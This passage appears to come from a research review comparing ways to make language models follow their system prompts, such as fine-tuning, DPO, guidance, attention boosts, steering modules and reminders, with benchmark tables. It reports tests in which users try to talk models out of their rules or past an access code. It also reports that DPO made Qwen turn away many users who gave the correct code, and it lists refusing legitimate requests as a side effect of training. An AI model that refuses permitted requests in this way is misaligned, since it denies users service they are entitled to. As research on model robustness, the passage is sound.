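Supervised fine-tuning made the model much better at resisting users who attacked its rules, but it more than halved the distractor score. DPO greatly improved the distractor score but made the model worse at the access-code game. Only the model trained with both methods did well on every test.

Supervised training made the model easier to distract in longer contexts, while DPO had the opposite effect. Both used mostly the same kinds of single exchanges, so the lack of longer conversations may not explain why supervised training made distraction worse. Mu and colleagues attribute much of DPO's success to the rejected answers, which show the model what to avoid.

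In the distractor test, adding more worked examples made the task harder for the trained model when they appeared as separate turns, with replies in the assistant's role, but not when they all appeared inside one user message. The added length was similar in both cases, so distance from the system prompt is unlikely to be the main cause of the drift. Camassa and Shiller's planted replies had a similar effect, and both results suggest that models copy what they appear to have done before.

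Training had some side effects. The combination lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.0% to 66.0%. The side effects were worse for Qwen 2.5 7B. After supervised fine-tuning, it admitted 85% of users who gave the right access code, but after DPO it admitted only 49%. DPO had made it better at keeping intruders out, partly by making it turn away more legitimate users too.

Mu and colleagues also tried the role vectors from *Instructional Segment Embedding*. The vectors tended to help slightly but made some scores worse. For Llama 3 8B, they raised the distractor score from 24.6% to 31.2% and lowered the constraint score from 59.4% to 55.7%.

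### Guidance before and after training

Mu and colleagues tested guidance on the released Llama model and on the version with both kinds of training. They tried ten values of γ from 1.1 to 2.0, with the usual plausibility threshold. The table compares the best result on each test with ordinary sampling, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Test | Released, no guidance | Released, best γ | Trained, no guidance | Trained, best γ |
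|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 51.9 (45.6–58.2) | 57.7 (51.5–64.0) | 66.5 (60.7–72.4) | 68.2 (62.3–74.1) |
| Distractors | 63.3 (58.9–67.5) | 78.8 (75.0–82.3) | 81.3 (78.0–84.7) | 83.9 (80.8–87.1) |
| Constraints | 66.6 (62.3–70.9) | 77.2 (73.4–81.1) | 84.0 (80.6–87.2) | 85.1 (81.7–88.3) |
| Rules | 62.3 (60.3–64.4) | 64.0 (61.9–66.1) | 85.3 (83.4–87.1) | 86.6 (84.7–88.4) |
| Access code | 55.4 (51.0–59.8) | 61.0 (56.6–65.3) | 77.8 (73.9–81.7) | 79.7 (75.9–83.4) |

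The scores without guidance differ from those in the previous table because they come from separate runs. The difference is small except on the rules test, where the released model scored 54.9% in one set of runs and 62.3% in the other. With guidance it scored 64.0%, a gain of 1.7 points over the matched score of 62.3%. Comparing it with 54.9% instead would overstate the gain as 9 points.

Mu and colleagues chose a different γ for each test, picking the best one after seeing the results on the same test cases. This exaggerates the gains, because the best of ten noisy results usually looks better than it should. Averaged over all ten settings, which avoids this problem, the released model still gains 12.7 points on distractors and 8.8 on constraints, so the benefit is real. The trained model gains an average of only 1.1 and 0.3 points, and four of the ten settings lowered its constraint score,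 so guidance may not have helped after training.

### Why guidance adds little after training

Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance amplifies the model's existing tendency to prioritize the system prompt. Another of their experiments supports this. The released Llama model met all the constraints in 66.6% of cases when they were in the system prompt, and in 77.9% when they were moved to the start of the user's message. The model could therefore follow many of the constraints it was ignoring, and guidance raised the rate to 77.2% with the constraints still in the system prompt.

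If guidance only amplifies a model's existing tendencies, it should help less when the model needs to learn something new. The table shows the improvement from guidance in the released model as a share of the improvement from training, using the best γ for each test.

| Test | Gain from guidance | Gain from training | Guidance as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors | 15.5 points | 18.0 points | 86% |
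| Constraints | 10.6 points | 17.4 points | 61% |
| Handwritten | 5.8 points | 14.6 points | 40% |
| Access code | 5.6 points | 22.4 points | 25% |
| Rules | 1.7 points | 23.0 points | 7% |

Guidance worked nearly as well as training when the model had to ignore irrelevant examples, but it barely helped when users tried to persuade the model to abandon a rule. This makes sense if the released model had only a weak tendency to resist such users.

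Training may also have made the same correction as guidance. In 10,000 of the DPO pairs, the preferred answer followed the given system prompt, and the rejected one answered the same user message under a different system prompt. In another 10,000, the rejected answer came from a version of the request with looser constraints. Guidance makes a similar contrast at every token, so a model trained on these pairs may already have a larger prompt gap, leaving guidance less to correct. Training must have done more than this, because it raised the rules score far more than guidance did.

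A third possibility is that the trained model was close to the highest score it could get. This is plausible for distractors, where OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 81.5%, almost the same as the trained Llama model. Errors by the judge could also keep every model below 100%. But o3-mini scored 93.8% on constraints and 83.3% on the handwritten cases, so much higher scores were possible on those tests, though an 8-billion-parameter model may have a lower limit.

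The evidence best supports a combination of the first two explanations, in which guidance brings out an ability the model already has, and training strengthens that ability while adding others. Measuring the prompt gap before and after training would test this. If the gap grew on the constraint test, training probably made much the same correction as guidance.

Mu and colleagues also tested a remedy closer to a reminder, where the model rereads its answer and edits it to follow the system prompt better. This raised the released model's distractor score from 61.9% to 69.8% and its constraint score from 66.2% to 70.4%, but lowered its rules score from 54.9% to 50.5%. Rereading and editing seems to help a model notice a constraint it forgot, but not resist a persuasive user.

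### Why split-softmax helped in only one study

Mu and colleagues tried split-softmax on the whole network and on groups of middle layers. They report little improvement from any version but give no figures. Li and colleagues had found split-softmax at least as good as guidance and reminders, but the two studies used different conversation lengths, tasks and models.

Split-softmax has the largest effect when the prompt has lost most of its attention. In many of Mu and colleagues' tests, a single user message follows a detailed system prompt. If attention is spread evenly across tokens, a 400-token prompt followed by a 100-token message gets 80% of the attention. With k = 0.5, split-softmax raises this to 89%, so the attention on each prompt token rises by only 12%, far less than it would late in a long conversation. The short conversations are therefore probably part of the explanation, but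 the boost should have had more effect on the longer distractor cases.

The task also matters, because split-softmax boosts every part of the system prompt by the same factor. Li and colleagues' prompts each gave one simple instruction, such as to reply in French, so almost any extra attention to the prompt would go to that instruction. The realistic prompts contained about five guardrails, and split-softmax can't single out the one that a particular message conflicts with. It also takes attention away from the user's message, which the model must understand to recognise a conflict.

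The differences between the models seem less important. Li and colleagues used one model with 70 billion parameters, while Mu and colleagues mostly used newer models with 3 to 8 billion. But SpotLight, which boosts only marked text, improved IFEval scores in newer models too, even though the prompts were short. Which tokens are boosted may therefore matter more than the model's age. Testing split-softmax with Llama 3.1 8B on Li and colleagues' conversations would show whether the model matters.

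### A newer comparison of guidance, steering and reminders

*DIAL*, published in October 2026, compares guidance with a steering module trained to reproduce the predictions guidance would make at randomly chosen strengths. Once trained, the module needs only one run of the model. The table shows the percentage of IFEval prompts for which each model followed every instruction. The module's setting in the last column corresponds to guidance with γ = 2.

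| Model | Prompt alone | Guidance, γ = 1.5 | Guidance, γ = 2 | Prompt and module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.6 | 77.1 | 75.4 | 75.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | 61.7 | 72.1 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 83.4 | 81.3 | 81.1 | 85.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 53.4 | 64.7 | 67.1 | 65.1 |

On four of the six models, the module matched, beat or came within half a point of guidance at γ = 2. This is direct evidence that training can reproduce much of the effect of guidance. The comparison somewhat favours the module, because its training data covered every type of instruction in IFEval. On types absent from that data, adding the module to the prompt raised the scores of four models and lowered those of two, in each case by at most 4.4 points.

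Guidance helped the two lowest-scoring models most and didn't help the highest-scoring one, as it would if it mainly corrected a shortfall. But this pattern didn't hold in Dong and colleagues' IFEval tests, where the weakest model gained little and the second-strongest gained the most.

*DIAL* also reports that guidance reduced Gemma-2-9B's throughput by 14% when the system handled one request at a time and by 59% when it handled 256. The loss was larger under heavy load because a busy graphics chip has no spare capacity for the second run that guidance requires. The module reduced throughput by only 1 to 4%, but it first needed about four hours of training on one chip.

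Steering a model more strongly towards an instruction's general meaning can make it worse at carrying out precise details. When an instruction required a particular word in a particular position, Gemma-2-9B succeeded 89.5% of the time with the prompt alone, 71.1% with the module at the setting in the table and 50.0% at twice that strength. Qwen2.5-7B followed all 31 instructions about which language to use without the module, but only 71.0% of them with it.

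None of these IFEval results come from long conversations. *DIAL*'s only test of long conversations is its ten-turn test of concepts. The table shows how restating the concept in every turn changed the overall score (out of 2) at the tenth turn.

| Method | Concept stated once | Concept restated every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 0.25 | 1.34 |
| LoRA | 0.16 | 1.36 |
| Prompt and steering module | not tested | 1.47 |

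When the concept was restated, the ordinary prompt performed about as well as the steering module trained with earlier turns, which received the concept only once. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that reminders work well late in a conversation. The test did not include guidance, so it can't show whether guidance still fades in newer models.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that prompting is competitive with common steering methods, and sometimes beats them, when text quality is also considered. It proposes steering only a short span, starting at the last token of the prompt, so that steering interferes less with the model's other abilities. In a long conversation, the effect of such a brief intervention could last only by relay or through the text the model had already written.

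### Access, cost and side effects

No experiment has compared every remedy over a long conversation. The table therefore combines results from different models and tasks, and small differences between its rows mean little.

| Remedy | Access needed | Running cost | Effect as the text grows | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Output logits | A second run for every token | Strong in the first round and weak later, in Li and colleagues' test | Errors at high γ, refusal of legitimate requests |
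| Attention boost | Attention scores inside the model | 6–32% more time for SpotLight on two models | SpotLight roughly halved the decline over five turns; split-softmax worked better early than late | Instruction echo, replies that neglect the user's question |
| Activation steering | Hidden states | 1–4% lower throughput for the *DIAL* module | Simple vectors failed over 20 turns; the module trained with earlier turns held steady over ten | Repetitive text, failure on exact wording |
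| Reminders | Ability to add text to the context | Extra input tokens | Worked best late in the conversation | Less room in the context, interrupted tasks |
| Training | The model's weights | None per token after training | Personas stayed consistent over 60 turns in one study; most others don't report results by turn | Refusal of legitimate requests, following withdrawn instructions |
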